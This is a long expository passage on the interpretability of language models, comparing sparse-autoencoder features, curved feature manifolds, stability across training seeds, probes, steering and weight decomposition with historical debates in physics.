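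Two separate features can look like one two-dimensional feature, so they needed a test to tell these apart. They call a feature reducible if, after rotating and shifting its axes, it splits in one of two ways:

- **Into independent parts.** The latitude and longitude of a place are an example, if knowing one says nothing about the other.
- **Into parts that never occur together.** Breeds of dog are an example, if each has its own direction and a dog has only one breed.

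A circle fails both tests. If one coordinate is cos θ, the other must be sin θ or −sin θ, so they are not independent. A straight line can pass through at most two of seven points on a circle, so the points do not separate into groups that each need fewer dimensions. Real data never meet these definitions exactly, so the researchers used two indices that measure how close a feature comes to splitting.

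A circle is a convenient way to store the days of the week, because adding two days means turning through two-sevenths of the circle. Engels and colleagues altered the circles inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models solved weekday addition problems, and concluded that the models compute with them. This conclusion is now less secure. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that Sheridan Feucht and colleagues later found that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

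Even if the circle is the real unit, much of the linear picture remains, because the circle lies in a fixed plane and the plane's contribution still adds to those of other features. But the assumption that one direction is enough for each feature fails.

### Covering a circle with directions

Suppose that a feature takes every position on a circle of radius 1, so that its activation is (cos θ, sin θ). A dictionary covers the circle with k evenly spaced directions and uses one at a time. If the nearest direction is at an angle δ from the activation, the best strength is cos δ, and the residual has length sin δ. The worst case lies halfway between two directions, where δ is π/k:

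worst relative residual = sin(π/k)

| Directions, k | Worst residual | Average unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.43 | 6.4% |
| 14 | 0.22 | 1.7% |
| 28 | 0.11 | 0.4% |

The error shrinks as features are added, but the circle doesn't determine how many there should be. Someone inspecting the larger dictionary would report 28 features and someone inspecting the smaller one would report seven, for the same network activity. The number k is a property of the dictionary rather than the network, just as the number of epicycles was a property of an astronomer's model.

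If two directions can be active at once, three are enough to rebuild every point exactly, but the sparsity penalty still falls as directions are added. With k directions, the strengths of two neighbours must add up to 1/cos(π/k) to rebuild a point halfway between them. That sum is 2 for three directions, 1.11 for seven and 1.01 for 28. An autoencoder can therefore lower its loss by adding directions even when its reconstruction is already exact.

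Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) observed this in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* ("manifold" is the usual term for a smooth curve or surface of this kind). They trained autoencoders on points from a circle, including versions with 4, 8 and 24 directions. The loss kept falling slightly as they added directions, and levelled off only after there were dozens.

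They worried that common curved features could use up directions that rarer features need. In their model, a feature's frequency falls with its rank i as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n directions falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that a dictionary of N directions discovers grows only as

N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α at 0.5 and β at 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger finds only 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was curved and the rest were ordinary, a dictionary with 100 million directions found only 3 million features when β was far below α.

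Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave like this, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. More encouragingly, they found that the autoencoders soon stopped adding directions when the circular feature varied in strength as well as angle.

The circle's residual is almost entirely nonlinear. By symmetry, the best linear prediction of it is a fixed fraction of the activation, and with seven directions this accounts for only 6 per cent of the residual's variance. Curved features could therefore produce an error like the 12.2 per cent in the dark matter measurements. But the circle's average error falls fourfold whenever k doubles, while the measured nonlinear error barely changed as dictionaries grew 64-fold. Either the larger dictionaries use their extra directions for something else, or the constant error has another cause.

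### Curved families in Llama

Many quantities besides the date vary smoothly. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curves and surfaces for age, temperature and colour in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved an activation along one of these shapes, the probabilities of the model's next words changed smoothly. They describe activations as

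activation ≈ point on shape 1 + point on shape 2 + …

with only a few shapes present at a time. If every shape is a straight ray from the origin, this becomes the linear hypothesis again. They use it as a model to reason with, and don't claim that networks obey it.

Ideally, an autoencoder would capture a shape with a small, fixed group of directions that spans the few dimensions in which the shape lies. Bhalla and colleagues tested five autoencoder designs for this, each trained on 500 million tokens, and kept only those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the group had more directions than the shape had dimensions. The directions acted as overlapping local detectors, and no compact group captured any shape. For the shape representing calendar years, most autoencoders learned some directions that became active every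 ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade.

The shape is still present in the sum, but nobody would see it by inspecting one direction at a time. Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups with a version of the Ising model, in which s is +1 when a direction is active and −1 when it is not. Two directions from the same shape tend either to appear together or to exclude each other, so the model gives them a strong positive or negative interaction. This method recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political bias without using them as input, and found a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues regard such grouping as "a workaround, not a solution", because it depends on how the autoencoder happened to divide the shape.

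### Seven spokes

Fitting a smooth curve through a few points does not show that a network uses the points in between. In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues tested this for the days of the week in Llama 3.1 8B, and checked the results in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They averaged the activations for each day, drew a smooth ring through the seven averages, and moved an activation around the ring in equal steps at an early layer. Activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly between days. Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes in a similar experiment, but they had moved the activation at a late layer, which left fewer layers that could respond unevenly.

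Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the gaps between days on the ring represent the time of day, with a sentence about Monday night, for example, falling between Monday and Tuesday. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees round the ring, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Almost all the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the ring. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size along a separate time direction changed it by one to two hours.

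In sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed on the line from the centre to one of the two days, so these sentences did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. The activation moved inwards as the odds became more even, and at even odds it was 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than in sentences with no uncertainty.

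These results change what the circle example implies for weekdays. Seven directions, one for each day, fit the seven states with almost no residual, and the error of 0.43 occurs only at positions that the network does not seem to use. Here the right value of k comes from the network, or from the calendar reflected in its training data. The length along each direction also tracks how strongly the sentence indicates that day, as the linear hypothesis predicts. A list of seven features omits the order of the days, which is preserved only in the overlaps between directions. In an even ring, the overlap is 0.62 for neighbouring days and −0.90 for days three apart.

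Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence has limits. Part of the uneven response comes from the model's scores for the names of the days, although a weaker sevenfold pattern remains without them. It is also uncertain how reliably a weak response marks the states that a network uses. Above all, the days of the week are the concept most likely to have separate states, because there are only seven of them. Colour and temperature might behave differently, and the researchers have not tested them in this way.

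### What each design can find

Autoencoders cannot determine the right number of directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the encoder's design also limits which concepts an autoencoder can isolate. A ReLU encoder, which sets negative values to zero, turns a direction on when a weighted sum of the network's activations passes a threshold. In a plane, the activations that turn it on all lie on one side of a straight line. Such a line can separate one weekday from the other six, but not a cluster at the centre of a ring from the ring around it.

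A design that keeps the k largest strengths divides activations by angle, which suits a ring better, but it uses the same number of directions for every input. It therefore cannot represent both a concept that needs one direction and a concept that needs five well. Hindupur and colleagues found that existing designs missed concepts that broke the assumptions built into them, both in artificial data and in real activations. Their new design, SpaDE, allows for both curved boundaries and varying dimension, and it found concepts that the others had missed.

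An autoencoder's results can depend heavily on one setting, the number of feature strengths it keeps. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features. An autoencoder that kept the 20 largest strengths recovered 98.4 per cent of the features, while one that kept 50 recovered 23.4 per cent. In a real language model, nobody knows the true features, so researchers can't choose this setting by checking how many of them the autoencoder recovers.

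Some representations fall outside all these designs. In 2024 Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to repeat what they had read. The smallest networks stored the items at different orders of magnitude instead of in different directions, and the researchers compared the result to the layers of an onion. In a simplified version with a single direction, the sequence 3, 7, 2 becomes the number

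3 + 0.7 + 0.02 = 3.72

The contributions still add, but no fixed direction gives the second item. The sequences 3, 7, 2 and 8, 7, 1 have the same second item, but their numbers, 3.72 and 8.71, are far apart. To read the 7 in 3.72, the network must first identify the 3, subtract it, and multiply what is left by ten.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that networks represent everything linearly, but it is weak evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny, the task was artificial, and the larger networks in the same study used linear representations.

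### A van der Waals correction or repeated patching

The best argument that these are corrections of van der Waals's kind is that a single direction describes a curved feature exactly in the limit where the angle its activations span shrinks to zero, just as the ideal gas law becomes exact as a gas becomes thinner. Suppose a feature's activations lie on an arc that extends an angle φ to either side of its middle direction. Using that direction alone leaves a relative residual of at most sin φ, which is 0.09 for 5 degrees and 0.5 for 30. The angle is a property of the network, since a researcher can measure it from the activations without choosing a dictionary size. The corrected description is still a sum of features, each with a strength, and only the shape of the features changes.

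Several results from 2025 and 2026 favour this view. The weekdays turned out to need directions and strengths after all. Michaud and colleagues' autoencoders stopped adding directions when a circular feature's strength varied. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) also identified a disturbance in the word arithmetic of Gemma 2 2B. Relations such as that between a country and its capital formed poor parallelograms, partly because one of the largest differences between activations reflected word length. Removing such irrelevant directions made the parallelograms much better, but some improvement was certain because the method chooses the directions that best separate the known relations.

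The dictionaries people train give some reason to think that linear decompositions are being repeatedly patched. Adding directions to cover a curve resembles the successive changes to the shape of Bohr's orbits. Each addition assumes that directions are the right units, so a smaller residual cannot test that assumption. The constant nonlinear error resembles the case of helium, where a far more elaborate model did hardly better than the simple one. The five designs that spread each shape over many directions also favour this reading, as do the concepts that existing designs miss. Bhalla and colleagues trace several known failures, including differences between dictionaries from different training runs, to the same mismatch between directions and shapes.

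Replacing a direction with a plane is a correction when the activations vary in two dimensions, while adding directions to a dictionary until the error looks small is patching. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the two, based on renormalization, the method physicists use to relate descriptions of a system at different scales. The paper treats the size of a dictionary as a cutoff, the finest detail that the tool can resolve. The network has its own cutoff, set by its training, and a good tool should not resolve finer detail than that. According to Gupta and colleagues' evidence, the network's cutoff for weekdays is seven, so a dictionary with 28 directions would make distinctions that the network does not.

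A physicist would then ask which results stay the same when the cutoff changes. In the circle example, k changes, but the plane and the rate at which the error falls do not. The average error drops fourfold with each doubling of k for any smooth curve, and about twofold for a curved surface, so the feature's dimension can be inferred from the rate. Quantities like these are better candidates for properties of the network than the number of directions.

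For the second mark, the assumption that each feature has one direction has a correction parameter, but the assumption that there is a definite list of features doesn't have one yet, since the cutoff changes the list's length without showing that any length is right. The third mark depends on an experiment that the dark matter results make possible. If curved features cause the constant nonlinear error, a dictionary of planes and curves should reduce the 12.2 per cent without using more active terms, and should also do so in layers and models other than the one it was designed in. SpaDE is a step towards such a dictionary, whereas Bhalla and colleagues only grouped directions after training. If the error stays the same, researchers will have to look for its cause elsewhere, perhaps in features that networks store by magnitude.

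## Whether features recur, can be detected independently and survive in rival accounts, 2025–2026

A direction in an autoencoder's dictionary could come from the network or from the autoencoder itself, so features need the kind of support that Perrin's unrelated measurements gave to atoms. Researchers have looked for such support by retraining autoencoders, training them on untrained networks, and searching for the same features with other tools.

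### Training the same autoencoder again

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a seed. If the features belong to the network, different seeds should lead to the same features. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained with different seeds on the same activations from Llama 3 8B shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order each time. Each autoencoder had 16,384 directions and kept the 64 largest strengths for each token. The researchers counted two features as the same if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, which allows them to differ by up to 46 degrees. This threshold is still strict, because the small GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions,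 and the cosine between two random directions in that space is typically about 1/√768, or 0.04.

Each feature from one run could reappear in any of 95 other runs. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of those runs, and about 10 per cent, the unstable ones, reappeared in at most 5 per cent. Training on 10 billion tokens instead of 1 billion lowered the unstable share only to about 8 per cent.

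Deleting some of the stable features from the sum damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings.

These shares depend heavily on the autoencoder's design, as Gerasimov's group found when they compared several on the same layer:

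| How the encoder chooses active features | Active per token | Variance explained | Features in nearly every run | Features in almost no other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Keeps the 32 largest | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Keeps the 64 largest | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Keeps the 80 largest | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Learns a threshold for each feature | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

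The most repeatable autoencoder design explains the least variance. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found an even larger difference in repeatability between settings in Pythia-70m, a very small language model. They trained three autoencoders for each setting and called a feature stable if it appeared in all three. The stable share was 64 per cent when the autoencoder kept 64 feature strengths, 56 per cent when it kept 128 and 3 per cent when it kept 256. At the last setting most of the dictionary had fallen out of use, but only about 16 per cent of the features still in use were stable. The share of a network's features that recur therefore depends on the autoencoder's settings.

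Features with close neighbours in the dictionary recurred more often across runs, although Lim and colleagues had expected every run to find the isolated ones. In a crowded region, a new run might produce a direction close enough to match by luck. But the matched features became active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 when the autoencoder kept 64 or 128 activation strengths, while the next-best matches had correlations near zero.

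A feature that recurs across training runs is not an accident of the random seed. But recurrence is weaker evidence than Perrin's agreement between different methods, because repeating one method also repeats its systematic errors. Every run relied on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions, so the runs could agree even if that assumption were wrong, just as astronomers who all fitted circles to the path of Mars would have found much the same epicycle.

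### Larger dictionaries

Changing the size of the dictionary tests more than changing the seed does. Of the three dictionaries that Templeton's group trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one feature for San Francisco, which became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This need not be a problem, because a larger dictionary may describe the same thing in more detail, as a more detailed map does.

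In 2025 Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that the comparison with maps fails and that autoencoders do not find "canonical units". They trained a second autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. It split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. In this case the larger dictionary's specific feature combined several broader ones, so neither dictionary had found the basic units.

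Sparsity can also make a general feature unreliable. If a dictionary contains features for both "San Francisco" and "Golden Gate Bridge", activating only the narrower one for a sentence about the bridge uses one fewer active feature. The narrower feature's direction can absorb the general meaning, so the San Francisco feature does not activate even though the sentence concerns the city. David Chanin and colleagues found this kind of absorption in real language models, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not remove it.

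In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) try to define a good dictionary. Its features and concepts should match one to one, with every concept covered and no feature unused, and only a few features should be active at once. A dictionary with too few features must therefore mix concepts or miss some, and one with too many must duplicate concepts or leave features unused. Zhang and Wang compare the growing list of other quality measures to epicycles.

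Tests of hundreds of autoencoders found that the features contributing most to total activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Averages over all features hide this difference. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most often active typically supplied about 8 per cent of the total activation on an input. Zhang and Wang define the right number of features relative to a set of concepts at a chosen level of detail. Their scheme can therefore show whether a dictionary suits a purpose, but it does not show that the network itself has a definite list of features.

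### What a feature has to beat

A feature that looks meaningful may reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automatic procedure could describe the features plausibly, and in several settings they scored about as well as features from trained models. One likely reason is that even a random network turns similar text into similar activations, so a direction can respond to "coffee" before any training.

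Recurrence distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although the features could still get high scores for their descriptions. So the stable half of the features in the trained GPT-2 reflects something the network learned. In 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues applied the same logic to the autoencoder by randomizing some of its parts. If a partly randomized autoencoder scores as well as a normal one, the score is not evidence for the directions that training found.

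Chance is another rival explanation. Someone who compares 32,000 features with a label will find many that seem to track it by accident. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a statistical method that controls the expected share of such false discoveries. It constructs a fake copy of each feature, which has the same correlations with the other features but no link of its own to the label. A classifier then receives the features and the copies together, and each feature gets the score

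W = |weight on the feature| − |weight on its copy|

If a feature carries no information about the label, its copy is as likely to outscore it as the reverse. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones arose by chance. Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active features at one layer of Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. At a target of 10 per cent false discoveries, 129 features passed, with scores of at least 0.158. At most 11 features can therefore have scored −0.158 or lower, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3 per cent and a twelfth would raise it above 10.

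Enkhbayar calls the other three-quarters noise or spurious correlations. That does not follow, because a feature for the past tense would fail a test about sentiment and could still be a good feature. The guarantee also assumes that the strengths follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for numbers that are never negative and often zero. The method is most useful for the narrower claim that a particular feature carries information about a particular label.

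Evidence for a feature has to be stronger than what the same procedure finds in an untrained network, what it finds with random directions, and what would turn up by chance across many tests. Each published study makes one or two of these comparisons.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, fitted to predict a property that people have labelled. It can succeed even if its direction isn't special, so it may not be the independent measurement that the fourth mark requires, although it needs no autoencoder.

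*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, October 2026) shows why a linear probe can succeed even on a random network. Given enough random nonlinear functions of an input, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of that input. In a simulation with two known quantities, a probe on a random network about 100 units wide recovered both as well as a probe on a trained network did.

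The researchers then drew scenes of people and animals with known positions and fed them to DINOv3, an image model. A probe on its activations accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in position. A probe on an untrained copy of the model accounted for 33 per cent, which rose to 66 per cent with better tuning of the probe. Much of a probe's success can therefore come from the richness of the activations rather than from the model's training.

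They proposed three further tests. The first reverses the probe and measures how much of the activation the property predicts. In one drawing style, the positions explained 21 per cent of the variance in DINOv3's activations, about a third of the maximum possible with any 12 numbers. In the untrained model, they explained only a twentieth of its maximum. The second test checks whether the property lies along the directions in which activations vary most. The third fits a probe to scenes in one drawing style and applies it to scenes in another. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one.

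The reversed probe is too strict a test for sparse features. Suppose an activation is an exact sum of 100 independent features of equal variance, in perpendicular directions. Each feature then predicts only 1 per cent of the variance, although the linear description is perfect. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance tests underrate sparse features and curved ones. The change of style is a fairer test, since it resembles trying a correction in a new setting. Probes can also fail on linear features when overlapping directions interfere. The experiments covered only image models, so how language models would score is unknown.

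### Steering and ablation

A probe can detect information in a network, but it takes an intervention to show that the network uses it. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated the main demonstrations from Claude 3 Sonnet on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features per layer. One feature in layer 18 responded to mentions of coffee in English, German and Japanese. Strengthening it made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. Weakening it stopped the model from using coffee to continue a sentence about a product from Brazil.

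Other features behaved less well:

- **A wrong label.** A feature in layer 29 with the label "references to coffee" responded to the letters "coff". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead of "coffin".
- **An erratic effect.** Strengthening a tennis feature slightly changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. Doubling the strength produced tennis.
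- **No expected effect.** The model answered a request for an example of a bird with "hummingbird". With a pigeon feature strengthened it answered "American Robin", at every strength the researchers tried.
- **Duplicates.** Five features in layer 18 had labels about coffee, and their responses to coffee-related words did not match the differences between the labels.

The "coff" feature responded to the same letters it controlled, which is good evidence that it is a unit but poor evidence for its label. The pigeon feature is more damaging, because nobody can say what the direction does. Ronge and colleagues show that a few successful demonstrations cannot support a general claim about features. The failures they report cannot support one either, because they chose their examples and do not estimate how often features fail.

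A dictionary direction can also match a feature's true direction and still never respond to that feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network that stored 22 invented features in eight dimensions, so the true directions were known. Bal trained autoencoders on it and counted a feature as matched if the closest dictionary direction had a cosine of at least 0.90 with the true one, ignoring the sign. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matching directions never became active when their feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one.

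The small example of two features in one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, explains part of this. A dictionary direction that points along the positive axis matches both features perfectly if we ignore the sign. But the encoder sets negative numbers to zero, so the direction becomes active only for feature 1. Deleting it while feature 2 is present changes nothing, because its strength is already zero. An experimenter can still push the activation the other way along the same line, and the network will behave as if feature 2 were there. Bal found five pairs of this kind, in which steering worked and deletion had no effect. In the poorly trained autoencoder, many directions were inert for a simpler reason, which is that only a few could be active at once and others were selected.

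Bal's audit of a published autoencoder for GPT-2 was much smaller. Of 83 concepts, 7 had a matching direction, and 1 of those directions was inert. A few directions were the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for real models, but it shows that the problem also occurs outside toy models.

Interventions have to allow for the residual too. If a researcher replaces an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction and edits a feature at the same time, the effect mixes the edit with the loss of the residual. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend keeping the residual and changing only the feature's contribution. For feature 1 this gives

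new activation = h + (new f₁ − old f₁) × d₁

Even a clean edit can mislead about which features a network uses. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues analysed a direction with two parts. One tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. Editing along that direction changed the answer through a route that the network did not otherwise use. Conversely, deleting a feature that the network does use may have no effect if another pathway takes over.

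### Hacking's electrons

Steering resembles the experiment behind a well-known philosophical argument for believing in things nobody can see. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking described physicists at Stanford who built a gun that fired electrons with their spins aligned. They wanted to know whether the weak force, which governs some kinds of radioactivity, distinguishes left from right. They used what they already knew about electrons to design the gun, and were not testing whether electrons exist. Hacking concluded that we should believe in things people can reliably use to investigate something else, even if the theories about them are mistaken.

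Most steering experiments fall short of this standard because they investigate the feature itself. Researchers strengthen the coffee feature, for example, to test whether it represents coffee. Templeton's group came closer when they asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They looked for intermediate steps and found active features for Bryant, Los Angeles and California, using the features as instruments to study the model's reasoning. Ronge and colleagues reply that only a few such examples are this easy to interpret, and that they do not show how the features interact.

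Hacking also required reliability. The physicists could calculate how their electrons would behave, whereas a researcher has to find by trial and error the strength at which a feature steers the model without breaking it. Another coffee feature that Ronge's group tried steered the model to coffee at a strength of 5, to tea at 6, and into faulty grammar at 8.

Caloric shows that people can manipulate something reliably and still be wrong about what it is. Engineers moved heat from furnaces to cylinders every day and used it to study gases. The heat was real, but it was not a fluid. A steering experiment likewise adds a real vector to an activation, but a strong push in an unusual direction can change the output whether or not the network already uses that vector as a unit. Critics of Hacking similarly argue that physicists firing electrons need some theory to know what they are firing. Evidence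 that a feature is a unit is therefore strongest when the direction responds to a property and also controls it at strengths that occur naturally.

### Useful features

A simpler defence of sparse features is that they are useful in practice, but the results compiled by Lamsiyah and colleagues are mixed. One benchmark tests methods for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. The simplest method, which adds the difference between average activations for different languages as a vector, scored 84.5. A version that used autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two versions edited different layers, so the autoencoder may not account for the whole gap.

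In one study of Gemma models, classifiers that used autoencoder features beat ones that used the ordinary activation at the last token. But the features lost much of their advantage when Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary classifiers access to every token. Prompt wording can matter just as much. Interventions on sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B improved accuracy scores by 37 points with one template and by 3 with another.

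Autoencoders have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. A probe needs a property that someone has already named and labelled, but an autoencoder can suggest new ones. Autoencoders can also help remove information. One system improved searches across languages by deleting the features that identify a text's language.

None of this settles whether the features exist, because caloric was useful too, even though it does not exist. Features could also be real even if a simple method outperforms them. An engineer can predict the pressure of a gas better from a fitted formula than from a crude model of molecules, although molecules exist.

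### Subspaces instead of directions

The fifth mark can be tested by asking which parts of the present account would survive in two of its rivals. One rival keeps the sum but replaces single directions with subspaces, such as planes. The unstable features are a reason to consider it, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that although individual unstable directions seldom reappear across runs, they concentrate in a region that does. The region's effective dimension was 59 to 65 per cent of the whole space's, compared with about 80 per cent for the stable features. Its main axes in one run described the unstable features of the other runs almost as well as those runs' own axes did.

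An artificial example shows how this can happen. The researchers placed 100 invented features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. The autoencoders all recovered the 80 almost perfectly and consistently found the plane, but the 20 features within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. With so many features in a plane, different sets of directions can describe the activations about equally well, and the random seed determines which set an autoencoder learns.

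The evidence in GPT-2 is less precise. Sixty per cent of 768 dimensions is about 460, and even a randomly chosen region of that size would contain on average 60 per cent of any direction's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that they have shown a possible cause of instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature.

Orbits had a similar ambiguity. For a hydrogen atom with no outside field, the old quantum theory gave different sets of allowed orbits depending on the coordinates used, but always the same energies. Physicists could have seen from this, while they still believed in orbits, that the energies were the safer part of the theory. By the same reasoning, the features that recur in nearly every run should reappear in a subspace account as one-dimensional subspaces. The tenth that almost never recur would not survive as separate units, and only the region they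 lie in would remain. The other 38 per cent or so recur in some runs but not others, and the present results do not show whether they would survive as separate units.

### Mechanisms in the weights

Parameter decomposition, the approach that Sharkey favours, would change more. Dan Braun, Sharkey and colleagues published a first version in 2025. It splits a network's weights into a sum of parts,

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

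and adjusts the parts to meet three conditions. They must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each should be simple. The simplest kind of part multiplies an activation h as follows:

P × h = (v · h) × u

It measures the activation along the direction v and writes the result along the direction u.

Linear features can reappear in this account as a special case. In a toy network like those Elhage's group studied, the first layer turns a list of feature strengths into an activation, and each column of its weight matrix is one feature's direction. If the features are sparse, the natural way to split the matrix is into one part per column, because an input that contains only features 3 and 7 needs only columns 3 and 7. Braun and colleagues recovered this split in a toy network. The feature directions survived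 as the directions of the parts' outputs, much as Bohr's energy levels survived in quantum mechanics.

In other cases the features would not survive. Suppose an autoencoder finds separate directions for coffee and tea, but every later layer uses only their sum. The weights that read the activation then contain a single mechanism for hot drinks. Similarly, a mechanism that added days of the week by rotating a plane would use both of the plane's coordinates at once, so the seven directions for the days would not be seven mechanisms. They would still describe where activations fall, but they would no longer count as basic parts.

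Weight-based accounts may not give a definite list of parts either. If two simple parts are always needed together, we can rotate their reading directions v₁ and v₂ and their writing directions u₁ and u₂ by the same angle, and the sum of the two parts stays exactly the same. Only inputs that need one part without the other can determine how to split the sum. The same ambiguity arises in autoencoders when many features share a plane. The toy networks had known answers, so success on them doesn't show that a large language model's weights have a unique set of parts.

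A weight decomposition could still provide an independent measurement, which training more autoencoders cannot, because its objective does not require activations to be sparse sums of directions. Researchers could compare the directions that its parts read and write with the features that recur across autoencoder seeds. Agreement would be closer to Perrin's kind of evidence than results from any number of new seeds, provided that an untrained network did not produce the same agreement.
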